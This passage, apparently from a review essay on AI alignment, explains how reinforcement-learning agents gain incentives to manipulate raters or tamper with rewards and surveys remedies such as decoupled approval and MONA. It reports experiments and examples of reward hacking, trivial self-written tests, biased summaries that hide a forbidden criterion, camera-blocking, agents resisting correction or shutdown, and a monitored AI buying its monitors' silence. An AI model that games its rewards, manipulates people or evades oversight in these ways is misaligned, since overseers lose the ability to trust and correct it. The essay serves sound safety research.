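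This calculation doesn't depend on what the assistant knows. A table with two entries would learn the same habit without representing the owner, the shelf or the reward. The chatbots that learned to deceive simulated users may have needed little more than this kind of learning.

But this process can strengthen only what the agent happens to try. Suppose a scheme has ten steps, the agent takes each correct step by chance one time in ten, and reward comes only at the end. The agent will complete the scheme about once in ten billion attempts. An agent that pursues reward and understands people could work out the whole scheme in advance. Training could also produce the scheme gradually if each step brought a little more reward than the last, as when flattery slowly makes the owner more dependent on praise.

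Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help developers find out why flattery is becoming more common in a model, even if they don't yet know whether the model pursues reward.

### What this changes for safeguards

If manipulation is only a habit, better ratings can remove it. Once the owner checks the top shelf before scoring, falsely saying "All done" no longer earns a better score, and training favours the honest reply. Turner therefore advises developers to focus on which ways of thinking their training strengthens. He also advises keeping the reward button away from an AI early in training, until it can predict what pressing the button would do.

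If an agent pursues reward, all it learns from the same correction may be when the owner checks. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have found few problems. Testing such a model requires varying what it believes about the grader. Reducing what the model can gain from manipulation is a more dependable safeguard, and it also works when the manipulation comes from habit. Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs for this, including agents that have short horizons, avoid risk, or imitate people instead of maximising reward.

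An agent that protects goals other than reward is harder to correct, because it may be behaving well during training to protect those goals. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and urge developers to disclose any they find.

The answer also affects whether one AI can safely monitor another. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen considers using moderately capable agents to watch a much more capable one. If the monitors also pursue reward, the agent they are watching could offer them the maximum reward forever in return for staying quiet, and they would have no reason to refuse.

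## Can an agent be designed with no reason to influence its raters?

Several designs change what the agent maximises so that, in theory, it gains nothing by influencing its raters, however capable it becomes, though it may still be able to influence them. The proofs depend on assumptions that hold when feedback is a number in a computer but often fail when it comes from people.

### A grid where the reward starts out wrong

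Everitt and Hutter compare the designs in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. Two floor tiles again hold the values of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but here the values start out wrong, with each rock worth +1 and each diamond −1. The user's tile lies next to the agent's starting position, on the way to the objects. The agent can cross that tile, which changes the values to what the user intended, or walk around it.

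A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, using whatever reward function is in force at the time. In a grid with one diamond and two rocks, it makes both kinds of object worth +1, for instance by avoiding the user and stepping on the diamond tile, and then delivers everything to the goal area. If all three objects fit there, the agent receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

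A better reward function doesn't solve this problem in general. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises its total reward meet five standard criteria for accepting correction and shutdown in every such environment. The paper proposes using several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first. Everitt and Hutter instead keep one reward function at a time and change which version the agent uses to judge its plans.

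### Judging the future by today's reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, when he designed "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the program judge every simulated future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward settings at that time. When a standard agent plans at time k, it values each later step at

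R(S_t; Θ_t)

while a current-RF agent values it at

R(S_t; Θ_k)

Stepping on the diamond tile changes later settings but not Θ_k, so the agent gains nothing from the new value.

With the same change, the assistant no longer gains by lowering the household owner's expectations. In the earlier example, it earned 0.4 a day for the 10 days it spent lowering them, then 0.95 a day for ordinary work. By her present standards, ordinary work is still worth only 0.7 a day. Over 100 days, the plan is therefore worth 4 + 90 × 0.7 = 67 instead of 89.5, less than the 70 from honest service.

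The agent also needs to assume something about how it will behave after its reward function changes. A "TI-considering" agent (TI for time inconsistency) predicts that it will then pursue the new reward. In the grid, it leaves both value tiles alone and delivers the rocks. It also avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop delivering rocks, which is a loss under its current reward function. A household assistant of this type would have an incentive to stop its owner from changing her mind, even if she had good reason to.

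A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. It crosses the user's tile because it is on the way to the rocks, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. But it has no reason to seek the correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep delivering rocks until somebody stopped it. It can also undo its own work, such as by filling the goal area with rocks and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

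Everitt and Hutter think that the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Among common training algorithms, SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will always take the best action, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

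### Learning what people intended

An agent that maximises the intended reward, rather than the currently installed reward function, does have a reason to seek correction. Everitt and Hutter call this design direct learning. The agent cannot observe the intended reward, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the heroin example, is a form of direct learning.

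In the grid, a direct learner that knows the user's correction is reliable goes to the user as soon as possible and then delivers the diamond. It has no reason to step on the value tiles, since doing so doesn't change what the user intended. If the grid also contained a source of bad advice, that advice would not change the agent's estimate.

Another approach is to use the reward function that people would have specified if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It therefore delivers the diamond, whatever values the tiles show.

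For the household assistant, the safe policy might be to wash the dishes and say nothing. The assistant would predict the standards its owner would have after a year of that policy, and judge its real work by them. A year of flattery would change the owner's real standards but not the predicted ones.

| Agent | What it does in the grid | Final intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and delivers everything | −1 |
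| Current-RF, TI-considering | Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | −2 |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | Crosses the user's tile on its way and delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learner | Seeks out the user and delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction and delivers the diamond | 1 |

The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how people's circumstances affect the reward functions they specify, whereas a direct learner needs its designers to tell it how feedback relates to the intended reward. But the counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant cooks a new recipe and the owner discovers that she hates coriander. If it had followed the safe policy and only washed the dishes, she would never have found out, so the assistant may disregard her complaint.

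### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what it means for an agent to learn its reward function without steering the result. In its main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent for advice and adopts the answer as her goal. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1.

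If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning process riggable. She would ask her mother even if doing so reduced her reward by 1 point whichever career she ended up with, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the child thinks that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent she asks, she expects an equal mixture of the two goals, so she can't shift that expectation towards banking by choosing whom to ask.

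A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. This is the child's situation if she knows that her parents agree but doesn't know which career they favour. In simplified notation,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and the sum covers every possible environment μ. The agent's history affects how likely it considers each environment, but not which reward function belongs to each one.

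Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still reward badly wrong behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. Either way, the goal is a white victory with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

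They also trained small agents on the career problem in a grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew it. Its official goal remained an equal mixture of the two careers as long as it asked neither parent, so it went straight to the money. This gave it an expected score of 4.9 under the mixed goal, but −0.1 as a doctor. A counterfactual agent, which used the answer its mother would have given, went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A household assistant with a riggable learning process might similarly avoid its owner when it expects her to ask for a clean oven.

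Whether an agent can influence its reward function can depend on how its instruction is worded. For example, an agent might be told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the process is again uninfluenceable, because forging a note doesn't change what would have happened.

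These guarantees make later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers would therefore have to decide many details in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If learning goes wrong, people can replace the process, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

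### Hibbard's choice between old and new values

Hibbard's designs involve a similar trade-off. His 2012 design was a response to the error he conceded that year, in which an agent scores a person's future by the values she would then have. Hibbard replaced u_later(h_later) with

u_before(h_later)

so that the agent judges her later life by the values she held at a fixed earlier time. The agent averages such scores over the people alive when it begins to act, after adjusting them so that it gains more by helping the least satisfied.

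The design has two stages because an agent needs to know people's values before it can safely act on them. The first agent learns a model of the world and the people in it but takes no actions, while separate AI systems with roughly human-level ability talk to those people. The second agent then uses the model to plan and act.

Hibbard offered no proof that his design prevents all unintended behaviour. He was confident that it would rule out human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible value. But this depends on how well the model predicts people's judgements.

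Like a fixed list of people, fixed values go out of date. An agent that began work in 1900 would still judge the world by the values of 1900. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard thought the agent should probably update its list of people and their values from time to time, but he saw risks in that too. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) describes the agent as relearning people's values periodically, perhaps at every step.

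His 2015 paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, explains why neither choice is satisfactory. If the agent uses people's latest values, it keeps up as those values change, but it can gain by changing them itself. If it scores everything by values from a single date, it can't gain that way, but it may have reason to stop the designers from moving that date forward, just as the TI-considering agent in the grid avoids the user.

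Hibbard chose the latest values, but added a rule that gives zero value to any action that raises scores by changing people. To apply it, the agent has simulated people value the same stretch of history twice, once with the values they held just before the action and once with those they hold at a later time n:

δ(n) = value judged at time n − value judged just before the action

A positive δ means that people have become easier to please. Suppose the assistant starts serving ready meals. The owner resents this at first but gradually comes to prefer it, so that δ is −0.06, −0.01 and then +0.04 at three later times. Hibbard's strictest version of the rule allows no positive δ, so the action gets zero. A looser version looks only at the total, which is −0.03, so the action passes. Another version gives more weight to later judgements:

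1 × (−0.06) + 2 × (−0.01) + 3 × 0.04 = 0.04

The total is now positive, so the action gets zero again. The unweighted total misses the manipulation because her early annoyance hides the trend.

A more serious weakness is that the rule compares two times rather than two courses of action. If the owner becomes easier to please because she has fallen in love, the assistant may get zero for whatever it did beforehand. It may also get zero for a cooking lesson she is glad she had. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would work, since the agent has to learn from past actions which future ones to avoid, and he expected statistical confidence at best.

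Carroll and colleagues found that the dilemma extends beyond Hibbard's equations. They compared eight natural ways of defining alignment when people's preferences can change, and each either could fail to prevent undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### A rater is part of the world

Everitt and Hutter's proofs require that the reward function or the user's feedback affect the world only through what the agent does in response, and that the reward for a state of the world not depend on the feedback. For direct learning, the feedback must also contain no information about how the world works, apart from what people want. Feedback from a person usually can't meet these conditions, though numbers on floor tiles can.

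Freezing the reward function doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to influence the owner, because her standards affect how she shops, tidies up and entertains friends as well as the scores she gives. Suppose the assistant judges the house by today's standards, and it is worth 0.7. If the assistant made her afraid of germs, she would clean up after herself, and the house might be worth 0.9 by today's standards, even though the assistant gains nothing from any change in her scores.

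Giving feedback can also affect the owner directly. She might enjoy being consulted, or feel guilty about giving a low score. If those feelings count towards her satisfaction, the assistant has a reason to influence the score even when it learns nothing from it.

The designers could try to exclude the owner's mind from what is evaluated and reward the assistant only for clean floors and hot dinners. But an assistant meant to make her happy has to take her mind into account. In 2019, Hibbard called it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed. Judging by her present values, an owner who already prizes contentment might approve of a future in which the assistant had taught her to expect less.

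Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a design for cases where people's preferences affect the rest of the world. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, as people's preferences often are. The agent calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would under some default action. In the germ example, the assistant would calculate its reward as if frightening the owner had no effect on how untidy she is, so it would gain nothing by frightening her.

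Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 but a person is blocking it, and the long path is worth 1. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent takes the long path, but it still takes the short one if the person has already fallen in by accident. Similarly, an assistant of this type could respond to changes in its owner's tastes with no reason to cause them.

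They show that their method is closely related to counterfactual rewards, uninfluenceable learning and several other safeguards. The method allows the delicate part to affect the rest of the world directly, which Everitt and Hutter's proofs do not, but it requires a model of what would have happened under the default action. Ordinary experiments generally can't establish such a model over more than one step.

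Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that people stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The users' preferences drifted more slowly than with an ordinary recommender, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if people's preferences are stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to do harm when it isn't trying to change them.

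### When the agent misunderstands its rater

A direct learner never observes the intended reward, so it can't check from experience whether it is interpreting people correctly. Designers often assume that people usually choose what is best for them but make random mistakes. That assumption fails when the agent has manipulated the person, as the heroin example shows.

A leading question can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that the owner wants home cooking or ready meals. It knows from experience that if it asks "You'd love a ready meal, wouldn't you?", she says yes 90% of the time, whatever she wants. But the model it uses to infer her wishes assumes that she says yes 90% of the time if she wants one and 10% if she doesn't. A yes would therefore raise its belief in ready meals from 50% to 90%, and a no would lower it to 10%. Before asking, it can expect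 to end up with an average belief of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The learning process is riggable, and an assistant that finds ready meals easier has a reason to ask.

In their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter propose a check that would catch this. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it predicts agree with what its beliefs about the true utility function imply. In the owner's case, the assistant predicts a yes with a probability of 90%, but its beliefs about her wishes imply 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. The mismatch rules out the question, so designers don't have to list leading questions as forbidden. But if the assistant hasn't noticed how agreeable she is, both probabilities are 50% and the check allows the question. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how designers can reliably make the two sets of beliefs agree when there is no tampering.

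Errors in the agent's idea of what people could want are more dangerous, because they can make it ignore objections. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person and the alternative is worth 1. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. With 10% probability, a programming error flips a sign, so that the agent values the action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the agent prefers the action whatever the person says about θ.

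If θ is 1, the person loses 50 from the action. This combination has a probability of 5% and lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the 2 the person can gain at best. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent treats it as more information about θ. Hard-wiring the agent to obey the instruction makes an expected value of 0.9 possible, unless the agent can avoid situations where it would receive the instruction.

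Earlier proofs that such agents defer to people don't apply here, because they assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning obeys a shutdown request. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

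Even an agent with a correct model has a reason to extract information. Everitt and Hutter warn that a direct learner might forcefully interrogate a user about her preferences. In the earlier example of an owner who wants one of four things each evening, guessing was worth 0.6 on average and a correct choice 0.9, so forcing her to answer every evening would add 30 over 100 evenings. A direct learner should subtract the distress this causes her, since she presumably doesn't want to be interrogated. But if its designers left that wish out of the preferences it considers possible, it will give her distress no weight.

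### Have developers tried any of these designs at scale?

As of late 2026, no company appears to have published a test of these designs in training a large language model. The tests that have been published are much smaller. The closest common practice is to keep a reward model fixed during a training run, but developers usually collect new ratings before the next run.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a practical version of current-RF optimisation. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using its current estimate of long-term reward, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If that estimate is never wrong by more than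 ε, the program rejects any experience that would reduce true performance by more than 2ε.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four small grids and with three simulated robots. In a grid with rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock to +10. An ordinary agent exploited the switch, while the new one kept prioritising diamonds. In all seven tasks, the new agent eventually performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long for the robots.

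The agent first needed experience without the exploit; otherwise, it did no better than an ordinary agent. In the tomato-watering world, it also needed a world model that remained accurate despite the bucket. Freezing the reward model after the initial training, with no further checks, worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

None of these tasks included a human rater. The program also checks an experience only if its reward differs enough from the predicted reward, and it keeps updating its predictions. An owner whose standards fell a little every week might therefore never trigger a check.

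*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the largest test of direct learning. Its assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier experiments. The assistant predicts the plan and the player's next moves from what the player has done so far. Its reward depends on whether each block matches the plan, not on whether the player approves.

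Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated player based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, an assistant trained to imitate a human expert at 1.7, and the expert at 4.0. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often worked out what was wrong and removed similar mistakes.

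The experiment shows that direct learning can work with a very large number of possible goals. It doesn't test whether the assistant would manipulate people if it had the chance, because the assistant couldn't talk to the players or change the plan they had been given. The researchers could also calculate the reward during training from the exact plan, but nobody has such a plan for what a household owner wants.

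Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task description and judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then get no reward for deceiving the simulated user, though it could still get reward by deceiving the judge.

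## Can training be arranged so that influencing raters does not pay?

Developers can make influence over raters less rewarding by changing what people give feedback on, or which actions get credit for that feedback. The agent still maximises reward under these methods, unlike in designs that change its objective. They work best against manipulation that pays off later or distorts every score equally. None of them reliably stops an agent from giving an answer that looks better than it is.

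### Why can't an agent detect corruption from its rewards?

In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled an agent whose rewards may be wrong. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function C to the standard model. In state s, the agent observes

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

where ṙ(s) is the intended reward. In most states C_s may leave the number unchanged. But in one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the intended reward is.

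"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, which is the intended reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything about its environment from the start. If any reward function could be paired with any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, suppose a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports maximum reward. The robot can't solve the problem by avoiding the shower and baking cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

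Limiting reward corruption doesn't help much by itself. Suppose the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt and many are good, and it can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent may still do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats its observed reward only as evidence about the intended one. Each state gives information only about its own reward, so the agent never gets evidence against a corrupt state that seems excellent.

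The household assistant would have this problem if its owner scored the evening at 0.9 whenever it served dessert first, and at 0.6 otherwise. She might enjoy those evenings more, or having dessert first might just make her score more generously. Serving dessert first more often would bring more scores of 0.9 but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The rater could help by rating the previous evening again at breakfast. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn about a state while it is in a different one. In their example, there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. In both states, it observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. An ordinary agent would observe each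 state's value only while in that state, so it could not rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the value of a state from any state known to be safe, or from a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, for example, five reports are enough because at least three must be right. The agent's average regret per step then falls towards zero.

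Everitt and colleagues made these assumptions with sensory errors in mind, and they note that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different ones. The assumptions fit especially badly when the assistant has changed a rater lasting­ly. If it has taught its owner to care mainly about games, she will have that preference whenever it asks, so asking her repeatedly will produce the same error. The assistant would need reports from someone it hasn't influenced.

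Where such reports aren't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest adding randomness. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the highest. They tested this in a small grid with some good tiles and one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. An ordinary Q-learning agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average intended reward of 0.01. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards and intended rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, though the results varied widely between runs. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, so it would do little if most high-reward states involved influencing the rater.

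### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training algorithm. The rater gives each action an approval score that accounts for its later consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval now, without adding up future rewards.

If the rater scores an action after the agent has taken it, the action can influence its own score. The assistant could avoid this by proposing every action and waiting for a score before it did anything, but the owner would have to stand by all day. Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait:

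1. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy: an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
2. It carries out a, which may influence the rater.
3. The rater scores k.
4. Training makes k more or less likely, depending on the score.

Suppose the owner's honest approval is 0.6 for mopping and 0.2 for flattery, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 0.5 to whatever score she gives next. In ordinary training, mopping gets 0.6 and flattery gets 0.7, so the assistant learns to flatter her. With decoupled approval, an assistant that flatters her half the time is equally likely to have just done so whichever action it asks about. The average scores are

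mopping: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85

flattery: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

Mopping keeps its lead of 0.4, and training favours it.

The proof generalises this example. Let δ(s, k) be the honest approval of k, and let c be the amount that the action taken adds to the score. The average update to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)]

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the part containing c equals E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]. The second factor is always zero, since probabilities add up to 1 and an increase in some of them must reduce others. The distortion therefore cancels out on average, and the agent learns as if every score had been honest.

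The guarantee from Uesato and colleagues requires the distortion to add the same amount to every score, an assumption they consider too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rater's score for those same actions. Suppose being flattered makes the owner add 0.9 to her score for flattery and nothing to her score for mopping. If the assistant flatters her with probability p, flattery gets an average score of 0.2 + 0.9p, which is higher than the 0.6 for mopping once p is above about 0.44. Flattery would therefore die out if it started below that rate and reinforce itself if it started above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could be extended to cases where such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

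The rater's approval also has to be accurate. If the assistant asks whether it should tell her that the top shelf is clean, she may approve because she wrongly believes it is. Decoupling keeps the action the assistant has just taken from influencing her score, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by what she doesn't know.

### Tests with movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in REALab, the simulated world in which Kumar and colleagues store the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. REALab has no protected reward channel, so although designers can send rewards, approval scores, demonstrations or other feedback, all of it must pass through objects that the agent can push. The designers keep a separate record of the true reward so they can measure tampering and performance on the task.

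Kumar and colleagues intend REALab as a unit test, a quick check for one specific fault before a design is used elsewhere. An agent that fails it has an incentive to tamper, but passing is weaker evidence of safety, because pushing a block in REALab is much simpler than persuading a person.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

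| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a protected reward had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so it presumably did so by accident. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than this agent moved the blocks.

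Much of the improvement came from using approval with a short horizon. Without decoupling, the approval agents still tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for one. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. This is encouraging because the distortions in REALab don't strictly meet the assumption in the proof.

But a neural network, not a person, gave the approval scores, and it had learned the task from the true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Real raters would also find it hard to judge actions that nobody took, since they would have to imagine the consequences.

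### Myopic training and feedback on each step

Myopic training, which leaves out later rewards, removes the assistant's reason to lower its owner's expectations, since doing so took 22 days to benefit the assistant in the earlier example. But it also removes the reason to fix the roof before winter, unless someone rewards the assistant on the day it does the work.

Process-based feedback can provide that reward. People judge each step of the work, such as each line of a mathematical solution, and not only the final result. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that this doesn't prevent manipulation if training also credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The agent then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, including through tricks nobody has noticed.

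MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It credits an action a in state s only with

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

where the second term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the owner lets the assistant write its own cleaning checklist. She scores the list and later scores how much of it the assistant completes. A thorough list gets 0.8, and the assistant completes enough of it to get 0.6. A list that says "make the bed" ten times gets only 0.5, but the assistant completes all of it and gets 1.

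thorough list: 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4

trivial list: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial list. MONA favours the thorough one because it compares only the scores for the lists themselves, 0.8 for the thorough list and 0.5 for the trivial one. The owner only has to score the trivial list lower, and doesn't need to work out why anyone would write it.

In a causal influence diagram of MONA, no path leads from the present action through later states to anything the agent is maximising, but a path through the overseer's present judgement remains. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

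### What happened in the MONA experiments?

The first experiment resembled the checklist example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, with no instruction to consider how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower observed reward, but its programs did better on a hidden set of good tests.

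Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since those tests were correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably favored comprehensive tests somewhat, although nobody had asked it to. The team didn't try rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for setting up a trick, but something else has to make the honest option more attractive. If the owner liked both checklists equally, which one the assistant wrote would depend on its existing habits.

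In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. It was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best score without using nationality was

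0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary model beat this score, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from data the original team released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy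 that always cheated, and it stopped cheating when trained with MONA.

None of these experiments used human raters. They are good evidence that MONA can prevent tricks that take more than one step, but they don't show how well it would work with a human overseer whom the agent can persuade.

### Approval has to come before the outcome

MONA loses its protection if the overseer bases approval on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the summary by the result. The cheating came back because the model learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries.

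The owner should therefore approve a plan because she expects it to help, rather than wait a month to see whether she is happy with the result. By then, the plan may have changed what makes her happy. But seeing results can also help raters recognise flattery that would do them no good, so Liang and colleagues have proposed showing them the simulated results of an AI's advice. Like a longer horizon, this helps only if people come to regret the manipulation.

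Raters' forecasts can also be wrong. In the interview, Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and a rater imagines the rest. The rater likes the imagined book without realising that it would be propaganda in favour of AI, so the AI gets a high score for the first step of a manipulative plan. MONA would not prevent this, because the rater approved of the plan.

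MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation that needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. This is a serious limitation for chatbots. Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings of individual replies already credit each reply mainly with its own rating, and such training can still encourage flattery.

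Developers also have to choose how much counts as one step. If the owner approved a whole month of housekeeping at once, the assistant could carry out a long manipulation within that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than people can judge accurately, though they are uncertain how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less observed reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Sometimes the ordinary agent got the extra reward by cheating, as in the programming experiment, but the MONA agent can also miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top Go players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

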